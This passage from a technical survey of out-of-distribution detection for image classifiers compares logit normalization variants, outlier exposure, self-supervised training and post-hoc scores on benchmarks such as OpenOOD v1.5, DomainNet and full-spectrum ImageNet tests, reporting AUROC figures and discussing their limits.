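$$p(y\mid \text{familiar},x)=\frac{p(y,\text{familiar}\mid x)}{p(\text{familiar}\mid x)}$$

Suppose we assign an unfamiliar image a 10% probability of being familiar and a 9% probability of being both familiar and a truck. The classifier outputs the ratio, 0.9, so it is very confident even though both probabilities are small. Hsu and colleagues therefore define each logit as a quotient, $f_i = h_i(x)/g(x)$, hoping the numerator will behave like the joint probability and the denominator like the probability of being familiar. The best variant uses cosines for $h_i$, and the largest $h_i$ is the detection score. They combine this score with a small change to the input image, as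 in the original ODIN, but choose the size of the change using only familiar images.

The training data doesn't indicate which inputs are unfamiliar, so the quotient encourages this separation of roles but doesn't guarantee it, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. LogitNorm also uses a quotient, with the ordinary logits as the numerator and $\tau\lVert f\rVert$ as the denominator. All three methods train with the quotient and then score images by the numerator alone.

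On CIFAR-100, Generalized ODIN raised AUROC for house numbers from 78.1% to 95.9%. Results on larger pictures were much less encouraging. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs from 173 of the 345 classes in DomainNet, which contains the same kinds of object in several styles. For photographs of the other classes, AUROC fell from 75.1% with plain softmax confidence to 69.8% with Generalized ODIN. For sketches of the trained classes it rose from 75.5% to 84.5%, and for quick doodles of them from 78.8% to 96.9%. The method was better than softmax confidence at detecting an unusual style but worse at detecting a new class, which is the opposite of what a detector needs if it should reject only new classes.

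In a comparison on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found that Generalized ODIN accepted 25.2% of OOD images on average and LogitNorm accepted 15.7%. They did not repeat the DomainNet test, so LogitNorm's gains on house numbers and textures may also come partly from style.

### Features that collapse

Researchers divided logits by their length before the method was used for detection. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) reports that logit normalization and a cosine loss improved ImageNet accuracy to 77.8% and 77.9%, about a point above ordinary cross-entropy training. But these networks' features were less useful than those learned with cross-entropy for other tasks, such as distinguishing car models. This is a worrying sign for detection, because an unfamiliar object may differ from the trained classes in the details that such a network has dropped.

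Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that when a ResNet-18 was trained with LogitNorm, its 512-dimensional features of CIFAR-10 training images varied mainly along a few directions. Variation in many other directions was close to zero. They call this dimensional collapse.

They also describe an origin collapse, in which unfamiliar images have feature vectors close to zero. It occurs under cross-entropy as well, and they argue that LogitNorm encourages it. Their reason is that the length of the logits is roughly proportional to the length of the features, so dividing by one amounts to dividing by the other. (The lower half of the bound they prove fails when there are more feature dimensions than classes, because a long feature vector can then produce logits of zero. Their measurements on four datasets do support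 the rough proportionality.)

It seems odd to count origin collapse as a fault, since LogitNorm's confidence is informative because unfamiliar images get short vectors. Ding and colleagues object that all uncertain inputs end up around a single point, although the network should be uncertain in many other places, such as the boundary between cats and dogs. Dimensional collapse seems more serious, at least for scores that rely on distances between features.

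Ding and colleagues also found that LogitNorm reduced accuracy more than the 2022 results suggest. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.3% to 76.3% on CIFAR-100, and training for twice as long did not close the gap on CIFAR-100.

Abrahao (2026), in *GEODE*, reports another problem with LogitNorm when training runs longer. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary network's near-OOD AUROC with softmax confidence rose from 80.3% after 100 epochs to 81.7% after 400. With LogitNorm it stayed at 78.6%. Abrahao attributes this to LogitNorm interfering with neural collapse, the late clustering of features that BootOOD relies on. The figures are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others.

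The energy score did even worse. After 400 epochs it reached 74.5% with LogitNorm, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary network, and on ImageNet-200 it fell to 29.7%, far below chance. The temperature of the energy score may partly explain this. When all the logits are small, negative energy at a temperature of 1 is close to $\log k$ plus their average, and the average logit is a poor measure of how well an image fits its best class. Wei and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100 when they combined energy with LogitNorm.

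### Distance to the decision boundaries

Ding and colleagues replace the length with the distance from an input's features to the boundaries between its predicted class and the others. On the boundary between classes $c$ and $i$ the two logits are equal. If $c$ is the predicted class, the distance to that boundary is the lead of $f_c$ over $f_i$, divided by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. Extended logit normalization, or ELogitNorm, averages this over all the other classes and divides the logits by the result:

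$$D(z)=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i\neq c}\frac{f_c-f_i}{\lVert w_c-w_i\rVert},\qquad L=-\log\frac{e^{f_y/D(z)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{f_i/D(z)}}$$

Suppose the logits are 6, 2 and 0, and the weight vectors are all a distance of 2 apart. The distances to the two boundaries are then 2 and 3, and $D$ is 2.5. Dividing the logits by $D$ gives 2.4, 0.8 and 0, so the first class has a probability of 0.77 inside the loss.

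Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities and $D$ unchanged but increases the length from 6.3 to 22.4. LogitNorm would therefore divide the new logits by a much larger number, even though the prediction is the same.

ELogitNorm has no temperature to tune. Doubling all the weights of the output layer doubles the logits but does not change the distances, so the size of the weights takes over the role of $1/\tau$. The method adds roughly a tenth to the arithmetic for a ResNet-18 with 1,000 classes and less than 1% with 100 classes.

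The argument that this prevents collapse is fairly loose. Ding and colleagues point out that the length is zero only at the origin, while $D$ is zero wherever all the logits are equal, which for CIFAR-10 is a space of 503 dimensions. That gives uncertain inputs more room, but it doesn't prove that training will spread them out. The measurements are better evidence, since the features varied more evenly over their dimensions than under LogitNorm.

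The largest test used ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-50 fine-tuned for 30 epochs. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard consists of other ImageNet categories chosen to resemble the trained ones. The iNaturalist pictures show plants. The figures are AUROC in percent, with softmax confidence as the score.

| OOD images | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 72.1 | 67.5 | 70.5 |
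| NINCO | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.2 |
| iNaturalist | 88.4 | 94.6 | 96.2 |
| Textures | 82.4 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| OpenImage-O | 84.9 | 90.8 | 92.0 |

LogitNorm improved detection on every set except SSB-hard, whose images most resemble the familiar classes. It lost nearly five points there. ELogitNorm beat LogitNorm on all five sets and recovered about two thirds of that loss, but it was still worse than cross-entropy training on SSB-hard. FPR95 also improved on iNaturalist, falling from 43.3% with cross-entropy to 20.8% with LogitNorm and 16.6% with ELogitNorm, but it worsened on SSB-hard, rising from 74.5% to 82.1% with LogitNorm and 76.9% with ELogitNorm.

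Results on smaller datasets mostly follow the same pattern. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ELogitNorm raised AUROC for house numbers from 78.4% to 88.6% and lowered it for CIFAR-10 images from 78.5% to 76.0%. The exception is when CIFAR-10 is the familiar data. Both losses then improved near-OOD detection, from 88.0% to 92.3% with LogitNorm and to 92.9% with ELogitNorm. This may be because telling ten distinct classes apart requires less detail than telling apart a hundred or a thousand.

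Ding and colleagues say ELogitNorm is compatible with most post-hoc scores, and on CIFAR-10 it improved all six they tried. On ImageNet-200 its effect depended more on the score. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy, improved slightly on far-OOD data but fell from 84.8% to 80.8% on near-OOD data. A score based on the distance to the nearest training features improved on both.

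Abrahao's own method, GEODE, takes the opposite approach to length and trains it explicitly. It makes artificial outliers by shuffling each feature dimension among the images of a batch, and then penalises the network unless their feature vectors are short. The target length is

$$t=0.2\,s^2\,r$$

where $r$ is the average length for familiar images and $s$ is the cosine between the outlier and the nearest class mean. An outlier that points halfway between a class and a right angle to it, with $s$ about 0.7, thus has a target of a tenth of the usual length. On CIFAR-10, near-OOD AUROC with the energy score was 92.3%, compared with 91.0% for LogitNorm and 87.6% for cross-entropy in the same experiments. On ImageNet-200, GEODE with softmax confidence scored 82.3%, one point below an ordinary network.

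## The three routes compared under common tests

The experiments described so far used different networks, outliers and test data, so their results cannot be used to rank outlier exposure, self-supervised training and LogitNorm. A common benchmark makes ranking possible if the test inputs are equally new to every network. This is hardest to ensure for outlier exposure, because its networks have already trained on some inputs from outside their classes.

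### What counts as unseen

Suppose a CIFAR-10 network trains with ImageNet photographs of guitars among its auxiliary outliers. A tester could then show it other ImageNet photographs of guitars, which are new images of an old outlier class; ImageNet photographs of pianos, which are a new class from an old source; or house numbers, which are new in both class and source. The house numbers are the most informative test of how the network handles unknown inputs. The guitars are the least informative, because the network has already trained to distinguish guitars from its own classes, so rejecting them is ordinary supervised classification.

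In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang, Yang and colleagues made sure that training outliers and test data came from different classes, which the first version of their benchmark did not guarantee. They built the outlier set for the CIFAR networks from ImageNet-1K. They left out the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, which is one of the test sets, and another 203 classes related to those in CIFAR, so 597 remained. For ImageNet-200, the outliers are the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K.

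As in the piano case, a CIFAR network trained on the 597 classes is tested partly on new classes from a source used in training, because Tiny ImageNet also consists of ImageNet photographs. The benchmark's two CIFAR collections provide a useful control because they share a source. When one is the familiar data and the other is the OOD data, a network can't easily use the source to tell them apart.

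Zhang and colleagues also set aside separate OOD images for choosing each method's settings, because some earlier researchers had tuned their detectors on the test data. However, the validation images for the ImageNet networks come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the test sets, so methods with settings to tune may have a slight advantage there.

### Results on four benchmarks

For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times with each method, normally for 100 epochs. For ImageNet-1K they used a single ResNet-50 per method, either fine-tuning an ordinary network for 30 epochs or using a network released by the method's inventors. The baseline in the table is an ordinary network with softmax confidence as the score. Near and far are mean AUROCs over the near-OOD and far-OOD test sets, and all figures are percentages.

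| Familiar data | Measure | Baseline | Outlier exposure | Rotation prediction | CSI | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0 | 94.8 | 92.7 | 89.5 | 92.3 |
| | Far | 90.7 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 92.0 | 96.7 |
| | Accuracy | 95.1 | 94.6 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 | 88.3 | 76.4 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| | Far | 77.8 | 81.4 | 88.4 | 66.3 | 81.5 |
| | Accuracy | 77.3 | 76.8 | 76.0 | 61.6 | 76.3 |
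| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3 | 84.8 | 81.6 | not run | 82.7 |
| | Far | 90.1 | 89.0 | 92.6 | not run | 93.0 |
| | Accuracy | 86.4 | 85.8 | 86.4 | not run | 86.0 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.0 | not run | 76.5 | not run | 74.6 |
| | Far | 85.2 | not run | 90.0 | not run | 91.5 |
| | Accuracy | 76.2 | not run | 76.6 | not run | 76.5 |

On CIFAR-10, all four training methods beat the baseline. LogitNorm orders 3.3% of far-OOD pairs wrongly, compared with 9.3% for the baseline, and rotation prediction does about as well. Both use no outliers, yet they do slightly better than outlier exposure on far-OOD data, though they are two points behind it on near-OOD data.

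On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure improves near-OOD detection by eight points, while rotation prediction worsens it by about four and LogitNorm by about two. All three improve far-OOD detection, rotation prediction by more than ten points and the other two by a little under four each.

ImageNet-200 shows the same split on a smaller scale. Outlier exposure gains 1.5 points on near-OOD data but falls 1.1 points below the baseline on far-OOD data. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.2 points, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. LogitNorm and rotation prediction gain two to three points on far-OOD data and lose one or two on near-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, LogitNorm's gain on far-OOD data again exceeds its loss on near-OOD data. Rotation prediction gains on both, but a half-point gain from a single network is weak evidence of improvement.

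This pattern fits the weaknesses that earlier experiments suggested. Similar objects often share an upright pose, which undermines rotation prediction, and LogitNorm seems to discard fine detail. Neither weakness matters much when the unfamiliar input is a texture or a house number.

The CSI results are probably not a fair measure of contrastive learning. Tack and colleagues reported 94.8% accuracy for CSI on CIFAR-10, well above the 91.2% here, and a CIFAR-100 network that mislabels 38% of familiar images looks undertrained. CSI also needs unusually long training, and Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing power to run it on ImageNet. The other three methods changed accuracy by no more than 1.2 points.

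### Where outlier exposure gets its near-OOD gain

The near-OOD figure for CIFAR-100 averages two test sets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues attribute outlier exposure's lead to Tiny ImageNet's resemblance to the training outliers. A rough calculation supports this explanation. Ding and colleagues measured an AUROC of 78.5% on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary CIFAR-100 network. If the baseline network here scored the same on CIFAR-10, its average of 80.3% implies about 82% on Tiny ImageNet.

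If outlier exposure left the CIFAR-10 figure at 78.5%, it would need about 98% on Tiny ImageNet, a gain of 16 points, to average 88.3%. This is plausible, because in 2018 outlier exposure barely improved a CIFAR-100 network's detection of CIFAR-10 images, and in later tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues it made that detection slightly worse. So nearly all of the eight-point gain in the average probably comes from detecting new classes in the source that also supplied the outliers. Any gain on CIFAR-10 images can't have been large unless detection of Tiny ImageNet improved much less than its similarity to the outliers would suggest.

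The CIFAR-10 result is more encouraging. Outlier exposure has an average AUROC of 94.8% over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Since AUROC cannot exceed 100%, it must have reached at least 89.6% on CIFAR-100, which is higher than the baseline's average of 88.0% over the two sets. Some of the improvement therefore seems to extend to pictures from a different source.

However, similar outliers do not guarantee a gain. Zhang and colleagues also tested MCD, which gives a network several output heads and trains them to disagree about outliers. With the same 597 classes as outliers, it reached only 77.1% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, three points below the baseline. MixOE, which blends outliers with familiar images, reached 81.0%. Training toward a uniform target evidently gains more from the similarity than either of these methods.

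Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on outliers helps mainly when the test data resemble those outliers. They did not try outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K, because they found it hard to collect outliers that did not overlap with the test data.

### Larger and finer-grained tasks

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested outlier exposure on small images, on ImageNet and on tasks with very similar classes in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. On small images, it gave the usual large gain. Using the 300K Random Images dataset as outliers raised the mean AUROC of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 from 93.4% to 98.6% over six OOD datasets, with softmax confidence as the score.

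On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised mean AUROC only from 78.7% to 79.6%, but its effect varied widely by test set. AUROC rose from 83.6% to 93.9% on house numbers and from 78.4% to 87.8% on textures. It fell from 78.2% to 73.7% on cropped LSUN scenes and from 79.6% to 73.1% on resized ones.

For the larger tests, Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which separates new classes from changes in image style. The familiar data were ImageNet-1K, or some of the classes in a collection of birds, cars or aircraft. For each, the benchmark has easy unfamiliar classes and hard ones, which are more like the trained classes. Wang and colleagues trained one version of outlier exposure with scenes from Places and another with YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million photographs from the web. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs, with the maximum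 logit as the score.

| Unfamiliar classes | Ordinary network | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easy | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet, hard | 75.1 | 75.6 | 72.6 |
| Birds, easy | 88.3 | 79.2 | 75.2 |
| Birds, hard | 79.3 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
| Cars, easy | 94.0 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| Cars, hard | 82.2 | 78.7 | 71.3 |
| Aircraft, easy | 90.7 | 88.4 | 74.2 |
| Aircraft, hard | 82.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 |

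Wang and colleagues conclude that outlier exposure struggles at scale. Their overall averages are 82.7% for the ordinary network, 78.9% with Places and 71.5% with YFCC15M. (These also count it as a success when a detector flags corrupted or artistic pictures of familiar classes. The individual results give higher averages for outlier exposure than the paper prints, 79.1% and 74.0%, but the order is the same.)

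The number of classes may not be the main problem. ImageNet is by far the largest of the four tasks, and outliers from Places helped slightly there. The largest loss with those outliers was on birds, a collection with only 200 species in total. The bird, car and aircraft classes all differ in small details, which photographs of scenes give a network no reason to learn. That explains a lack of improvement better than a loss of nine points. Perhaps the network became less confident about the backgrounds of its own bird photographs, which resemble scenes.

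The choice of score matters on ImageNet but not on birds. With the energy score, even the YFCC15M outliers improved detection of the easy ImageNet classes, from 79.8% to 81.5%. On the easy bird classes, the energy score gave 88.8% for the ordinary network and less than 79% for both versions of outlier exposure.

### Distance from the outliers

Wang and colleagues think that outlier exposure does well on small benchmarks because its outliers resemble the test data. To check this, they measured how far each OOD dataset lies from the outliers in feature space. If $z_i$ is the feature vector of an OOD image, scaled to length one, and $z_{i,1}, \dots, z_{i,K}$ are its $K$ nearest neighbours among the outliers, the distance for a set of $n$ images is

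$$\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{m=1}^{K} d(z_i,z_{i,m})$$

Detection got worse as this distance grew, on both the small and the large benchmarks. A second measure, which compares the two sets of features as whole distributions, gave the same result. Wang and colleagues also searched the familiar images and the outliers together for the nearest neighbours of individual test images. The neighbours were outliers on the small benchmarks but often familiar images on the large ones.

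This evidence is only a correlation. Another weakness is that the neighbour search used networks trained with outlier exposure, which have learned to separate outliers from familiar images. Such a network may place test images near the outliers because it rejects them, regardless of what they look like.

A more direct test is to change only the outliers. When Wang and colleagues replaced 300K Random Images with YFCC15M on CIFAR-10, mean AUROC over the six OOD datasets fell only from 98.6% to 97.5%, still four points above the ordinary network. AUROC rose from 97.3% to 99.6% on Places scenes, but on resized LSUN scenes it was 94.4%, no better than the ordinary network's 94.9%. So rejection learned from a very different collection carried over to some test sets but not all.

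The change mattered much more for unfamiliar classes that resemble the familiar ones. In one test, the network learned four CIFAR-10 classes and then had to reject 50 classes from CIFAR-100. The ordinary network had an AUROC of 90.2%. Outliers from 300K Random Images raised it to 98.7%, and those from YFCC15M lowered it to 88.2%.

This difference has two likely explanations. The random images may include some of the 50 test classes, an overlap that OpenOOD v1.5 excludes. They also share a source with CIFAR, so the network has to learn what the pictures show. If the second explanation is right, outliers that look like the familiar data would be good for near-OOD detection, as would outliers that resemble the unfamiliar data. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

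Wang and colleagues also examined the largest activation in each of the network's four main blocks. In an ordinary network, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs produced very different activations in the early blocks but more similar ones later on. After outlier exposure, familiar and unfamiliar images produced similar activations in the early blocks and more different ones in the later blocks. Outlier exposure seems to act mainly on the later layers, where features are usually more abstract. The network could still be using a shortcut, because later layers can also encode the style of an image collection.

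### How strong is the baseline?

An improvement over ordinary training is less impressive if other simple changes to the loss also produce it. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) tested cross-entropy and three other general-purpose losses on the OpenOOD data, using a ResNet-18 and five runs for each loss. It did not test outlier exposure, rotation prediction or LogitNorm.

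Their prototype loss gives each class a central point in feature space and turns an image's distances from these points into class probabilities. The average precision loss ranks images by their score for each class and trains the network to place members of the class above all others. The triplet loss compares an image $a$ with an image $p$ of the same class and an image $n$ of another:

$$L=\max\big(0,\;D(a,p)-D(a,n)+1\big)$$

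$D$ is the squared distance between feature vectors. If the two distances are 0.8 and 1.2, the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero once the image of the other class is farther away by at least 1.

On CIFAR-10, the triplet loss had the highest near-OOD AUROC, at 88.9% against 88.2% for cross-entropy, and the average-precision loss had the highest far-OOD AUROC, at 92.3% against 91.0%. On ImageNet-200, cross-entropy had the highest near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, at 83.5% and 91.2%. The triplet loss reached 74.4% and 84.7%, and its accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy. Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets are harder to form when there are many diverse classes. They also used a different detection score for the triplet loss, the distance to the nearest training image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

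LogitNorm, rotation prediction and outlier exposure produced gains of four to seven points on CIFAR-10, several times larger than any of these. Such gains clearly involve more than replacing one reasonable loss with another.

On CIFAR-100, however, the ordinary network of Genç and colleagues reached a far-OOD AUROC of 80.5%, compared with 77.8% for the one in OpenOOD v1.5. They had tuned the learning rate for accuracy, and they scored inputs by the entropy of all the class probabilities instead of the largest probability alone. LogitNorm (81.5%) and outlier exposure (81.4%) beat this network by only about one point, and the results of both methods varied by more than a point between runs. Rotation prediction, at 88.4%, still beat it by about eight points.

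A more specialised loss may do better than the general-purpose ones. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, 2026) reports that training with ListMLE, a loss for learning ranked lists, improved AUROC by at least 1.5% over cross-entropy and reduced FPR95 by more than 7%. But an epoch on ImageNet-200 took 1,402 seconds, compared with 1,046 for LogitNorm, and the method needs 300 to 500 epochs instead of about 200.

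### Scores that need no retraining

OpenOOD v1.5 also includes twenty post-hoc scores for ordinary networks. The next table compares the best of these in each test with the best result from outlier exposure, rotation prediction or LogitNorm. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| Test | Best post-hoc score | AUROC | Best training method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | KNN | 90.6 | Outlier exposure | 94.8 |
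| CIFAR-10, far | ViM | 93.5 | LogitNorm | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100, near | Maximum logit | 81.1 | Outlier exposure | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100, far | RMDS | 82.9 | Rotation prediction | 88.4 |
| ImageNet-200, near | Temperature scaling | 83.7 | Outlier exposure | 84.8 |
| ImageNet-200, far | ASH | 93.9 | LogitNorm | 93.0 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | ASH | 78.2 | Rotation prediction | 76.5 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | ASH | 95.7 | LogitNorm | 91.5 |

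KNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images. RMDS compares the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class with the distance to the training data as a whole. ViM adds a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which familiar features vary most. ASH removes most activations in a late layer, simplifies the rest and then usually computes the energy.

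Training methods score highest on every test with small images, but ASH scores highest on three of the four ImageNet tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training methods may need larger networks or longer training to work on large datasets. Short fine-tuning may have limited some of them on ImageNet-1K, but it can't explain the results on ImageNet-200, where Zhang and colleagues trained the networks from scratch. The training methods' remaining lead on ImageNet-200 was on near-OOD data, where outlier exposure reaches 84.8% with 800 classes of outliers. In later experiments, Ding and colleagues matched that figure by using the SCALE score with an ordinary network.

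Picking the best of twenty scores after seeing the test results favors post-hoc methods. Six different scores appear in the table, and one that works well on ImageNet can do badly elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, ASH had AUROCs of only 75.3% on near-OOD data and 78.5% on far-OOD data, both more than ten points below plain softmax confidence. The training methods get the same advantage, but the choice is among only three.

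Post-hoc scores may not require retraining, but their performance also depends on how the network was originally trained. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong (2025) compared two generations of ImageNet networks from torchvision, a widely used software library. The newer networks classify familiar images more accurately but are worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 95.8% but lowered mean AUROC with the energy score from 94.5% to 83.5%.

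The methods also differ in how much time and memory they need after training. Outlier exposure and LogitNorm with softmax confidence are as fast as an ordinary classifier. Zhang and colleagues found that rotation prediction, KNN and ASH could be orders of magnitude slower than the simplest scores. KNN also has to store the features of the training images.

### Combining methods

Changes to training and post-hoc scores can reinforce each other. AugMix, a training technique designed to make classifiers robust, mixes several altered versions of an image. On near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix alone raised AUROC by 1.5 points over the baseline of 76.0%, and ASH alone raised it by 2.2 points. Together they raised it by 6.1 points, to 82.2%, the best result in the benchmark at the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more varied training images lead a network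 to rely on features that really belong to its classes, which would make those features more useful to ASH.

Other pairs of training method and post-hoc score work badly together. RegMixup, which adds blended images to normal ones in training, gave a near-OOD AUROC of 84.1% on ImageNet-200 with softmax confidence but only 79.4% with ASH. Outlier exposure also leaves little for a post-hoc score to improve. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Wang and colleagues, softmax confidence, maximum logit and energy all averaged 98.6% after outlier exposure. Adding ReAct, which cuts off unusually large activations, lowered the energy result to 84.5%, compared with a drop of only about one point on the ordinary network.

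None of these comparisons includes a network trained with two of the three routes. Outlier exposure and rotation prediction are an obvious pair to combine, since on CIFAR-100 outlier exposure is best on near-OOD data and rotation prediction is best on far-OOD data. In the one-class experiments of 2019, training on both objectives beat training on either alone for every CIFAR-10 class. But those networks had only one normal class and used outliers from the same web collection as CIFAR. With many classes and outliers from another source, a combined network might keep both strengths, or it might still reject near-OOD images well only when they resemble its outliers.

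## Ordinary and adversarial changes to inputs

Most of the tests so far use clean pictures of the trained classes. In practice, a familiar object may be blurred, badly lit or drawn in an unusual style, and the detector should still accept it. The detector should also reject an unfamiliar input that somebody has altered slightly to fool the network.

### Full-spectrum testing

Full-spectrum testing counts altered pictures of the trained classes as ID. Zhang and colleagues built such tests for ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K by adding three collections to the usual ID images and leaving the OOD images unchanged. ImageNet-C has 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise; ImageNet-R shows the trained classes in other styles; and ImageNet-V2 contains newly gathered photographs.

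On ImageNet-1K, most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC. For an ordinary network with softmax confidence, near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% and far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 72.3%. AUROC is an average over the ID images, of which 45,000 are clean and about 50,000 are altered. For the near-OOD average to fall to 60.8%, the AUROC for the altered images alone must be roughly 47%. This means the network is more confident on an image of a new class than on an altered image of a known class slightly more than half the time.

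The altered images are also hard to classify. Accuracy fell from 76.2% on clean images to 54.4% on the mixture, which implies about 35% on the altered ones. Rejecting an image that the network would have misclassified can be useful, so some of the lost AUROC would not matter in practice.

Among the trained methods, MOS lost the least. It sorts the classes into broader groups and uses both the classes and the groups for classification and detection. Its near-OOD AUROC fell from 72.9% to 66.2%, which by the same calculation means about 60% on the altered images. On clean images, however, its AUROC and accuracy were both three points lower than the ordinary network's.

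There is also reason to expect trouble with self-supervised objectives and logit normalization. Rotation-prediction error seems to rise with covariate shift, and Generalized ODIN, a close relative of LogitNorm, was better at flagging sketches of trained classes than photographs of new ones.

Augmenting the training images to make them more varied helped somewhat. All six methods that Zhang and colleagues tried raised accuracy on the mixture by 1 to 3.5 points and near-OOD AUROC with softmax confidence by 0.5 to 2.7 points. The best combination was AugMix with SHE, a score that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class. The pair's near-OOD AUROC was 69.7%, compared with 61.2% for SHE alone, but far-OOD AUROC stayed at 83%.

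### Outlier exposure and shifted photographs

Outlier exposure could make this problem worse, because it trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on images unlike those it learns to classify. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, three times each. They measured accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on images of the same classes from two other datasets, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these shifted images by more than 10%. It improved the detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

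A network can name the right class with a probability of only 20%, so low confidence alone doesn't reduce accuracy. The drop in accuracy must come from a change in the order of the logits. This may happen because, when the logits for an altered image of a dog are nearly equal, a small disturbance is enough to give the wrong class the highest logit.

The choice of test sets may also have contributed. STL-10 and most of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as do the outliers, so the network may have learned to assign low confidence to any image that resembles ImageNet's. This can't fully explain the result, because the corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs come from a different source. Li and colleagues also report a significant loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a loss of less than half a point with nearly the same training settings. The result is a serious warning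 about one set of outliers, and the experiment would be worth repeating with others.

### Uncertainty between classes

The experiment is part of a wider argument by Li and colleagues that detectors built on classifiers measure the wrong thing. Softmax confidence and related scores measure the network's uncertainty about which of its classes fits an input, but a detector should measure whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network can be uncertain about an input from the training distribution and confident about one from elsewhere.

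Familiar inputs can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, so a good classifier should have low confidence on them. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the familiar inputs, the AUROC for separating them from images of new classes was about 60%.

Classifiers can also show little uncertainty about the class of an unfamiliar input. A small network trained only on CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks gave dogs almost the same confidences as trucks, so no score based on class uncertainty could separate the two. Striped textures caused the same problem for ImageNet networks, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, a threshold on softmax confidence that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average.

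Li and colleagues don't think the usual remedies solve this problem. Adding a reject class explicitly trains the network to recognize unfamiliar inputs, but the examples in that class have to resemble the unfamiliar inputs it will receive. They trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the reject class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's weights. This uncertainty shrinks with more training data, even though unfamiliar inputs are as common as before.

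Estimating how common an input is among the familiar data doesn't solve the problem either. In one example, familiar inputs are numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar ones have a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect model of the familiar numbers rates an input by its closeness to 0, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. Treating larger numbers as less familiar gives 92%, but this ranking corresponds to a very poor model of the familiar data, centred infinitely far below 0.

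The argument shows that these scores must fail on some inputs, but they still work well on many far-OOD tests. It also applies less well to outlier exposure than to ordinary training. In the ideal case, the confidence of a network trained with outliers depends partly on $r$, the probability that an input is familiar and not one of the training outliers. This probability does measure unfamiliarity, but only relative to those outliers.

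Two papers from 2026 are relevant to the dispute, and neither rejects the critique. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) accepts that a gap exists between detectors trained only on familiar data and an oracle also trained on the OOD data. But it traces part of the failure on one benchmark to a training class mistakenly included among the OOD images. Correcting the mistake raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. Some poor results may therefore come from bad tests rather than a badly posed problem.

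*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studies classifiers trained with some wrong labels. When such a classifier misclassifies a familiar image with low confidence, the image's energy score falls in the same range as those of OOD images, so the detector confuses the two. Li and colleagues describe the same confusion, although wrong labels probably make it worse.

### Training for both aims

SCONE, which Haoyue Bai, Gregory Canal and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a network to classify altered images of familiar classes and to reject images of new classes. It uses labelled images and an unlabelled collection of the kind a system gathers in use, which mixes ordinary and altered images of familiar classes with images of new ones.

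SCONE builds on WOODS, which rejects as much of the unlabelled collection as it can while still accepting nearly all labelled images. The labelled images keep the detector from rejecting ordinary photos of dogs, but a blurred photo of a dog may fall just outside the boundary. SCONE therefore requires the energy of the labelled images to be inside the boundary by a margin.

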